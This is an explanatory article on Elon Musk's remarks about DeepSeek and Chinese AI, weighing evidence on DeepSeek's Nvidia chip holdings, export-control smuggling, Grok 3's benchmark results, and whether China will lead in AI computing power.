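# Elon Musk's comments on DeepSeek and China's AI capabilities

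## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and what did Musk say about it?

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, also runs xAI, the AI company that makes the Grok chatbots. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI. Musk has commented publicly on Chinese AI since January 2025, starting with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models unsettled American technology firms and their investors that month. His early remarks were mostly dismissive. By July 2026, he was telling the editor of The Economist that Chinese companies may well come to lead the field, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克称美国出口管制作用有限* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site.

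### DeepSeek's models and their price

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions. Stanford researcher Charles Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Liang was already buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, and that he hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities.

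Two DeepSeek models caused the excitement of January 2025. V3, which DeepSeek described in a technical report in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Mok puts it on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model built on V3. It works through a problem at length in text before it answers. Mok compares it to OpenAI's o1 and puts its price at about a tenth of o1's. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

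The training cost caused more surprise than the quality. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about eight weeks with every chip running. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million. The company stated in the same report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and Mok points out that it also excluded the purchase of the chips. Press accounts often applied the figure to R1 as well. For example, Greg McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, some 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost OpenAI.

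American companies were planning on a much larger scale. Days earlier, the White House had announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure programme with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. If a couple of thousand reduced-grade chips were enough for a model near the front of the field, investors had reason to question how many more would be needed. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. They rose about 9% the next day, recovering less than half of the loss.

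The type of chip mattered because of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The rules of October 2022 barred Nvidia from selling China the H100, its top chip at the time, so Nvidia designed the H800 to comply. According to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but lower network bandwidth, so it exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a disadvantage when thousands of them work on one model. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023, when new rules banned those sales too and left Chinese buyers with the H20, which is worse for training. All three chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. A Chinese company could therefore have bought H800s legally before the ban, but a large stock of H100s would have raised suspicion of a violation.

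### The replies on X

Musk said nothing about DeepSeek for roughly a week after R1 came out, which Danny D'Cruze (2025), in *Elon Musk finally breaks silence on Chinese AI by DeepSeek*, called uncharacteristic. On 27 January he wrote "Obviously" on X under a clip of a CNBC interview with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Wang said in the interview that his company's tests showed R1 level with the best American models or ahead of them. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he added, "which they can't talk about, obviously," because of the export controls.

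Wang had made claims about the number of chips, their type, a breach of US rules and a motive for concealment. He presented the number as his understanding and, in the remarks McKenna quotes, gave no source for it. It is unclear from Musk's reply which of these claims he accepted. His "Obviously" repeats an adverb Wang had used about the secrecy, so on the narrowest reading Musk meant only that a company with forbidden chips would of course keep them quiet. D'Cruze read the reply more broadly and reported that Musk agreed with Wang's theory. That is probably right in general, since people do not usually write "Obviously" under a claim they doubt. But the reply is too little evidence to cite Musk as a source for the figure of 50,000, or for the chips being H100s rather than H800s. SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000 chips, but of mixed Hopper types, and expressly denied that this amounted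 to 50,000 H100s.

A stock of 50,000 chips would also not contradict the V3 report, which gives the number DeepSeek used for one training run. Wang's claim does conflict with another statement McKenna attributes to DeepSeek, that it had access only to H800s and older A100s.

On the same day, Musk endorsed a much fuller analysis posted on X by Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, a Boston hedge fund. Baker began by granting that R1 "is real with important nuances". He thought the important advance was in inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers. He wrote that using R1 through DeepSeek's paid interface cost 93% less than using o1, and that a high-end workstation could run the model locally.

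Baker thought the $6 million figure was badly misleading, and he quoted DeepSeek's own list of what it had left out. He argued that a lab could train a model as good as R1 in a $6 million run if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters of chips. He added that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to GPT-4o or o1. He was referring to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. He thought the export restrictions would lose much of their purpose if Chinese companies could do this freely.

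"Interesting analysis," Musk replied. "Best I've seen."

This endorsement is more informative than "Obviously", though it also covers several claims at once. Baker's point about the $6 million is well founded, because DeepSeek had said the same. His point about OpenAI's models was an inference, which he described as probable. As McKenna reports it, the post also does not depend on smuggled H100s, so someone could accept all of it and still think that Wang had the wrong chip.

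By 30 January Musk had also answered Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, who had praised DeepSeek's achievement as proof that the value in AI lies in data and not in expensive hardware. Musk wrote, "Lmao, no." This reply is as curt as the one to Wang but much less ambiguous, because Benioff had made a single claim and Musk denied it. D'Cruze reports that in the same days Musk also posted a laughing emoji under a user's joke that R1 had "leaked from a lab in China", a reference to the dispute over the origin of Covid-19, but the emoji makes no claim about DeepSeek.

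The only view of his own that Musk posted on X that week was that hardware still matters a great deal. Wang made the claim about hidden H100s, and Baker made the claims about the accounting and the reliance on OpenAI.

Musk had both a commercial and a political interest in the subject. xAI competed directly with DeepSeek and had staked its future on very large numbers of Nvidia chips, a plan that would have looked extravagant if Benioff were right. Musk was also working for President Trump, who had taken office on the day of R1's release and put him in charge of a drive to cut the federal workforce. Mok notes that the new administration was reportedly considering tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China, including a ban on the H20, so a suggestion that a Chinese company had evaded the existing rules was relevant to that decision. Musk's replies did not call for any particular policy. Trump's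 response was milder, calling DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and "very much a positive development".

### The Berlin interview and the promise of better models

Musk gave his only extended answer that month by video link to the WELT Economic Summit, an event held by the German newspaper Die Welt. He probably spoke on 27 January, the day of the Nvidia crash and the "Obviously" post, because a photograph published with a report by Delfs, Wilkes and colleagues (2025) shows a protester outside the Berlin venue that day. Few people outside the hall heard him until Die Welt released the recording, which happened on 8 February according to Asia Business Daily's *Musk*.

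He was warmer there than on X. In TechNode's version, he predicted that "they will do many great things, DeepSeek being one of them". TechNode took "they" to mean the team behind DeepSeek, but the wording fits Chinese engineers in general at least as well, since it counts DeepSeek among the things "they" will do. He then said that DeepSeek was not "some complete revolution in AI" and that "xAI and others will soon be releasing models that are better than DeepSeek".

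These were Musk's own assertions, and the last was a prediction that people could check within weeks. He raised it on 13 February, speaking by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said Grok 3, xAI's next model, was a week or two from release and in tests so far was "outperforming anything that's been released, that we're aware of", as quoted in the Bangkok Post's *Musk says his new AI chatbot outperforms all rivals*. He also told the audience that at times he found the model "scary smart", a phrase Bloomberg used in its headline, *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025).

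xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February in a livestream on X. Clare Duffy, in *Elon Musk debuts Grok 3*, reported for CNN that the company claimed better results than DeepSeek-V3 and several American models in mathematics, science and coding, but that the comparison with R1 was unclear. Two days later the company published scores in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). With the reasoning mode switched off, they compare with V3's as follows.

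| Test | Subject | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 52.2% | 39.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.0% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 79.9% | 75.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 43.6% | 24.9% |

The margin ranges from 4 points in general knowledge to 24 in programming. xAI made these measurements itself, but some outside support came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Grok 3 reached the top of the site's rankings, and VentureBeat noted that it placed above V3.

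R1, a reasoning model, was the harder rival. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article on the launch, lists R1 among the models that Grok 3's reasoning version beat in mathematics, science and coding. It reports that Grok 3's reasoning version scored 85% on GPQA, with OpenAI's o3-mini next at 80%. OpenAI had released o3-mini at the end of January, so the "others" in Musk's prediction had delivered too. xAI got its best results by letting the model use much more computation on each question. In one setting, cons@64, the model answers a question 64 times and the most frequent answer counts. xAI reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME that way. Tech Edition reports that a dispute followed because, on first attempts, Grok 3's reasoning version scored below o3-mini at its high setting on that exam, and slightly below o1 at medium. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons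 as well.

The dispute was about OpenAI's models, and it counts against Musk's claim in Dubai that Grok 3 outperformed everything on the market. His more modest promise in Berlin, that better models than DeepSeek's would come soon, held up within a month.

xAI used vastly more hardware to get there. Musk said at the launch that Grok 3 had taken ten times the computing power of Grok 2. The research group Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3 against 3.0 × 10²⁵ for its predecessor, which is nearer fifteen times, and lists it as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶. Accounts of the number of chips differ. *Grok 3 Scales Up* credits xAI with 200,000 H100s, but Tom's Hardware has the main phase of training on 100,000 and the expansion to 200,000 coming later. xAI's own post agrees better with the lower number, since it speaks of the 200,000-GPU cluster as the place for larger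 models still to come.

R&D World reports about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3 and 2.8 million for DeepSeek's V3, a ratio of around 70 to 1. The Grok 3 figure is rough and second-hand, but it is plausible, since 100,000 chips would reach it in twelve weeks. An hour on an H800 is also close to an hour on an H100 because the two chips have equal computing power. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, Grok 3 would have cost about $400 million, again excluding research, staff and failed experiments.

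Musk could fairly take the result as support for his answer to Benioff, because the company with far more chips had produced the better model. But xAI had used seventy times as many GPU-hours for a lead of 13 points on AIME 2024 and 4 on MMLU-Pro, which also shows how efficiently DeepSeek had worked. It is hard to judge how much of that lead came from the hardware, because xAI disclosed neither Grok 3's design nor its training data.

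## Did DeepSeek have far more Nvidia chips than it disclosed?

DeepSeek probably had far more chips than its papers mention, but it never published a total, and it could have bought most of the others legally. In the remark to which Musk replied "Obviously", Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, that they were H100s, and that it kept quiet about them because having them violated US export controls. The evidence that DeepSeek had a large fleet is much better than the evidence that the fleet was made up of H100s.

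### What DeepSeek disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the model's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), took 2.664 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Spread over 2,048 chips, the total is 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

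The hours DeepSeek stated are believable for a model of V3's design, and it did not need hidden chips to train V3 in that time. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the work in an 8-bit format, which runs faster.

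A company with a much larger fleet could have reported the same training run. With 50,000 H800s, the run would have taken about 56 hours at best, and longer in practice because chips lose time waiting for data from one another. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 over eight weeks would have been 4% of a fleet that size, leaving the rest free for experiments and for serving users. SemiAnalysis points out that AI companies generally own many more chips than they use for any one run.

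DeepSeek gave no hardware figures for R1 in January 2025. SemiAnalysis thought the omission was deliberate, arguing that the true amount of compute would have revealed more chips than the company's account suggested. DeepSeek supplied the figures in September, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and then R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

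That is about 5% of the hours V3 took. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the sum is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. If DeepSeek's figures are right, SemiAnalysis misjudged what the omission meant, since a run on 512 chips doesn't show whether DeepSeek had a large fleet. The figures do leave out preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, the generation before Hopper.

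DeepSeek's engineers had described 10,000 A100s a year before this mention of the chips. Reuters nevertheless treated it as the company's first admission that it owned any, in a story CTV News published as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the engineers built a cluster of about 1,250 machines with eight A100s each, using chips they chose in 2021. The paper is the best source for the often-quoted figure of 10,000. The investment was legal because High-Flyer made it before the first US chip controls of October 2022.

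Together, the papers account for about 12,000 chips, of which 2,048 are Hoppers. DeepSeek wrote the papers to explain how it had built a cluster and two models, and none gives the company's total chip count.

### The estimate of 50,000

Wang offered no evidence for his number. SemiAnalysis published its own estimate on 31 January 2025, a few days after Musk's reply. Its estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and it wrote that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which also includes the A100s.

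| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | DeepSeek's papers | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 2,048 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | None | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | None | Yes, as of January 2025 |

SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared these chips, which were in several places, and used them for trading as well as AI. It did not claim that DeepSeek owned them all. Its remark about orders also leaves some doubt about how many of the H20s had arrived.

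SemiAnalysis sells a model of the world's supply of AI chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes part of its method, which compares the number of GPUs leaving the countries that make them with the number installed in known data centres. This can show that chips are unaccounted for, but finding out who has them takes other information. CSIS reports that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources for information on DeepSeek's holdings. The firm keeps its detailed analysis for subscribers, so the public cannot check how many sources it had or how they knew.

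SemiAnalysis was also more certain of some figures than of others. It put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips in the table, but said it was "confident" only that spending was "well higher than $500M". At the same average price, $500 million would buy about 18,000 chips, which is about 50% more than DeepSeek's papers describe but far fewer than 60,000.

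A congressional report from April 2025 gives the larger number but adds no independent support for it. The House Select Committee on China announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee took its figure from SemiAnalysis. The 50,000 Hoppers and 10,000 A100s in SemiAnalysis's breakdown add up to exactly 60,000.

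Other evidence also suggests that the fleet was large. SemiAnalysis mentions DeepSeek job advertisements that promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. In their 2024 paper, An and colleagues wrote that AI developers needed clusters of "at least tens of thousands of GPUs" because researchers often train several models at once. DeepSeek also needed chips to run its models for the public, and the training figures do not include them. Its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store by 27 January. The H20 is well suited to running models because it has more memory than the H100 and faster memory access.

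On this evidence, DeepSeek more likely than not had access to tens of thousands of advanced chips in January 2025. The figure of 50,000 depends on one firm's unpublished sources, and 30,000 would fit the other evidence equally well.

### H100s or H800s?

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s is the design of its software. The H800 exchanges data with other chips at about half the H100's rate, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025). This is a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because its parameters form many small sub-networks, or experts, spread over many chips, and each token has to travel to the few experts that will process it. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level code for these transfers and a scheduling method, DualPipe, that keeps the chips calculating while the data travel.

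Ben Thompson, an analyst cited by CSIS, observed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections. A company training on H100s would have had much less reason to work so hard on them. CSIS adds that this supports DeepSeek's account of V3 but does not prove that the company owned no H100s. Some Chinese news reports claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

Nvidia's internal records support DeepSeek's account of V3, but they may not independently confirm it. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted records showing that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. According to one internal report, V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Those words come directly from the summary of DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff may simply have copied them.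 Still, the staff had worked with DeepSeek's engineers, and nothing the chairman quoted suggests that they doubted the figure. He complained that Nvidia had helped a Chinese company get nearly the best available performance out of H800s, which assumes that DeepSeek had used them.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had access to "large volumes" of H100s (Taipei Times, 2025). The official spoke anonymously and gave no number. According to US officials cited in a later Reuters story on CTV News, DeepSeek procured these chips after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Three industry sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had some H100s but probably far fewer than 50,000, according to Notebookcheck.

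Nvidia had a strong interest in denying that its banned chips had reached DeepSeek, and officials who wanted tighter controls had an interest in saying that they had. The industry sources and SemiAnalysis broadly agree, although they may have drawn on the same people. DeepSeek probably had some H100s, perhaps several thousand. Wang and some others put the number at 50,000, and Musk publicly endorsed Wang's remark, but SemiAnalysis estimated only 10,000 H100s.

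### Did DeepSeek hide chips because they were illegal?

If SemiAnalysis's breakdown is right, about 50,000 of the 60,000 chips were of types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at some point before February 2025. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the ban. CSIS reports that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, though not all of that was for AI chips. It adds that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. SemiAnalysis attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster mainly to the slowness of the export controls.

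The H100s are different because, as CSIS notes, the ban on them covered even Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If DeepSeek owned any, listing them would have meant admitting a breach of US law, so Wang was right that it would have had a motive for silence. But a company that had broken no law would normally be silent too, since AI developers rarely publish an inventory of their hardware. A privately owned hedge fund has further reasons for discretion.

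DeepSeek might also have used H100s without importing any. The State Department official alleged that it had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to access American chips remotely through data centres in the region. Renting computing power abroad was a well-known gap in the rules. "Access to" large volumes of H100s could therefore mean rented chips, bought chips or both. When Reuters asked whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, the official declined to say.

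The House committee's wording was also careful, despite the tone of its announcement. It said DeepSeek's chips "may have been" obtained by circumventing the controls. The summary of its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), refers to tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export", a description that also covers H800s bought lawfully before October 2023.

In January 2025, Nvidia called R1 an excellent advance and said it showed how developers could create new models using "compute that is fully export control compliant". Saleem quotes the statement at length in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Many readers took it as a rebuttal of Wang, but Nvidia was describing how someone could build such a model. It did not say how many chips DeepSeek had or whether all of them were legal. Nvidia's shares were falling the day it issued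 the statement, much of which explained why running reasoning models requires large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

No one has published proof that DeepSeek had broken export controls by January 2025. Wang's explanation applies at most to the H100s, which make up a fifth of the Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

### Blackwell chips and V4

The allegations became more serious at the end of 2025, when they extended to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Its unnamed sources said that buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the equipment makers to inspect the sites, and then took the machines apart and shipped them to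 China. According to DigiTimes, couriers carried some of the GPUs across borders in suitcases. Nvidia said it had found no credible proof of such "ghost" data centres and called the idea "far-fetched", but promised to follow up any leads.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before release, and would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the hardware. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) presents this as confirmation by the US government. The official's claim is the firmest official statement so far about DeepSeek's use of banned chips, but it comes from one anonymous person who showed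 no evidence. DeepSeek did not respond.

The model, V4, came out in April 2026. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that DeepSeek had withheld it from Nvidia and AMD before release, and *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reported that Huawei had several weeks to adapt its software. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes a model of about GPT-5's quality that runs on Huawei chips. Running a model is much less demanding than training one, so DeepSeek may still need Nvidia. V4 could run on Huawei's chips even if the official was right that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's.

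An earlier attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which also reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. This gives DeepSeek a plausible reason to have wanted Blackwells, but it does not show that the company got them. Which chips it used to train V4 remains disputed.

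None of this is direct evidence about Wang's claim, because Nvidia was only beginning to supply Blackwells when he spoke, and DeepSeek had already finished V3 and R1. If DeepSeek smuggled chips in 2025, it might well have done so in 2024 too, but it would have had a stronger reason in 2025, after the legal supply of H800s had ended and its American rivals had moved to better hardware.

### Smuggling into China on a large scale

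By late 2026 there was much better evidence that banned chips were reaching China in large numbers. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues wrote that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up there. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips, at least fifteen times the number Wang attributed to DeepSeek.

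The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's private data, but the authors support it with public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this gap is innocent, because China lists goods by the country that made them, while Taiwan lists them by the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell.

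The servers' prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the authors argue that only AI machines cost that much. They put the value of this trade at around $11 billion or more in 2026. They also cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A year earlier, Nvidia had called reports of smuggling through such data centres far-fetched.

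These figures make the claims about DeepSeek's Blackwells easier to believe, since they show that a Chinese company could have bought such chips through intermediaries. They are much weaker evidence about January 2025. Average prices in the trade data rose sharply only in 2026, a year after Musk's reply, and customs statistics do not identify the final buyers. When Wang spoke, there were already reports of H100s reaching China on the black market, but Sherwood News found no evidence at the time that any had gone to DeepSeek.

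## Will China lead in AI computing power, as Musk predicts?

China is unlikely to overtake the United States in AI computing power before 2030. It has the electricity, as Musk says, but it cannot yet make enough good chips. His argument relies on a chipmaking breakthrough that may come too late to matter by that date. Musk usually attaches a condition to these forecasts, which makes them weaker than the headlines suggest.

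### What Musk has forecast

In August 2025, Musk wrote on X that Chinese companies would be xAI's toughest competitors because they had so much electricity and were so good at building hardware. He went much further in January 2026 on Moonshots, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, saying that on current trends China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", meaning the computing power to train and run AI models. Briefly's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* also quotes him as saying that China "probably will have more chips". Diamandis used the phrase "running circles" in the conversation when talking about energy, but the introduction to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026) attributes it to Musk, as a warning about China's lead over the United States in AI compute and solar power.

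Musk used his strongest language in February, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Patel suggested that without a miracle in robotics, China would dominate AI, electric cars and humanoid robots. Musk replied, "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate." The innovations he named were humanoid robots, AI that can act in the physical world, and rockets that lift a million tons a year into orbit. Tesla and SpaceX are working on all of them, so the forecast was also an argument for his own companies.

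By July he was more cautious. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he saw a "good chance" that Chinese AI firms would become "the leaders at some point". The forecast gives no date and concerns companies, which could lead without having the most computing power.

Musk's reasoning hardly changed over the year. Data centres need both chips and electricity. In the February interview, which Cheeky Pint also published, he said that chip output was growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had made a similar point at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said that a lack of electrical power was limiting AI in the United States. If electricity becomes scarcer than chips, the country with the most electricity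 has the advantage, provided it can also get chips. US export controls keep the best chips from China, so Musk's conclusion also requires China to learn to make them.

### Electricity

Musk told Patel that China would pass three times US electricity output "this year", meaning 2026. That is too high. According to Ember, an energy research group, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, 2.3 times the US total of about 4,400. Three times the 2024 US output would be about 13,200 terawatt-hours, 32% more than China generated that year. Diamandis said on his podcast that China had added 500 terawatt-hours in a year. Two years at that pace would bring China's total to about 11,000, or 2.5 times the 2024 US output.

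China's lead in electricity output is still very large, and it is growing. But total output is a poor guide to AI capacity because AI uses so little of it. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw about 1.5 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use about 13 terawatt-hours, or 0.12% of China's 11,000. A fleet twenty times as large would need about 260 terawatt-hours, which China's grid adds in roughly six months. China could therefore power far more AI chips than it has, and generating more electricity would not give it more chips.

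Abundant power does help in one way, by letting China use less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend chips, used 2.3 times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computation. That would be a serious drawback for an American operator waiting for a grid connection, but China can tolerate it, provided there are enough Ascends to buy.

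Musk's argument is stronger for the United States. The same twenty-fold fleet would use about 6% of American electricity output, and US developers have had trouble connecting large data centres to the grid. But he also told Diamandis that the United States has a peak output of around 1.1 terawatts and uses only half a terawatt on average. He said the country could double the energy it delivers each year without building new power plants by charging batteries at night and discharging them by day. That is optimistic, since many existing plants would have to burn more fuel, and Musk has a commercial interest in the idea because Tesla sells the batteries. If he is even partly right, though, the American shortage is a problem of investment and permits that could ease within a few years.

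### Chips

The chip figures are much less favourable to Musk's forecast. In 2025, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The catalogue covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and it sorts them by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the shares are roughly right, China started with a fifth of the American total. If China's computing power then tripled every year while America's doubled, China would need four years to catch up with the United States, and longer to exceed the rest of the world combined.

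Chinese factories were not on course for anything like that. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading AI chip at the time, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The 910C has about four-fifths of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the planned output was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. China already had 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips, so smuggling may have brought it more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in 2026.

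Nvidia's output is growing as well. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 2% in 2027. By these estimates, Huawei is falling further behind in chipmaking, which is the opposite of the trend Musk described in January. His forecast makes sense only if he meant the trend in electricity and assumed that chips would follow.

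Musk told The Economist that he expected China to overcome its chip shortage by building its own lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. He said China was "closer than most people realise to solving the lithography problem". The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and spoils more chips.

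There is some evidence for Musk's optimism. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Musk has guessed that China will solve the problem in two to three years, which means between mid-2028 and mid-2029, counting from the July interview. That is a reasonable guess for the first working chips, since it falls between the official target and the insiders' estimate.

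ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first EUV prototype to chips on the market. China can move faster because it knows the method works and can hire people who have worked with it, but mass production would still require dozens of reliable machines. Memory is another obstacle besides lithography. SemiAnalysis concluded in 2025 that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip, limited Huawei's production more than the supply of processors did.

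### Are Chinese models better for the compute they use?

Musk has also credited Chinese companies with getting the best results per unit of compute. If he is right, they could lead in AI with fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3 was an early example of this. The strongest recent example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model impressed Musk, according to The Economist.

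*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023 and only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, scored 163.

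Kimi K3's score of 158 is five points below the best American score, a small but not negligible gap. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month. At that pace, American models would have passed 158 around February 2026, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. The estimate is rough because SCSP read the older scores off a chart.

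These scores measure the model's quality, not how efficiently Moonshot made it. Testing Musk's claim properly would require knowing how much compute went into Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing the model. Counting only the chips inside China would overstate Moonshot's efficiency.

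Distillation raises another objection. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers benefits from the compute Anthropic spent on Claude, but its own compute total includes none of that. Baker had raised the same issue about R1 in the analysis that Musk praised.

According to SCSP, Anthropic said in disclosures in February and June 2026 that four Chinese firms had conducted at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and had used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts.

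| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

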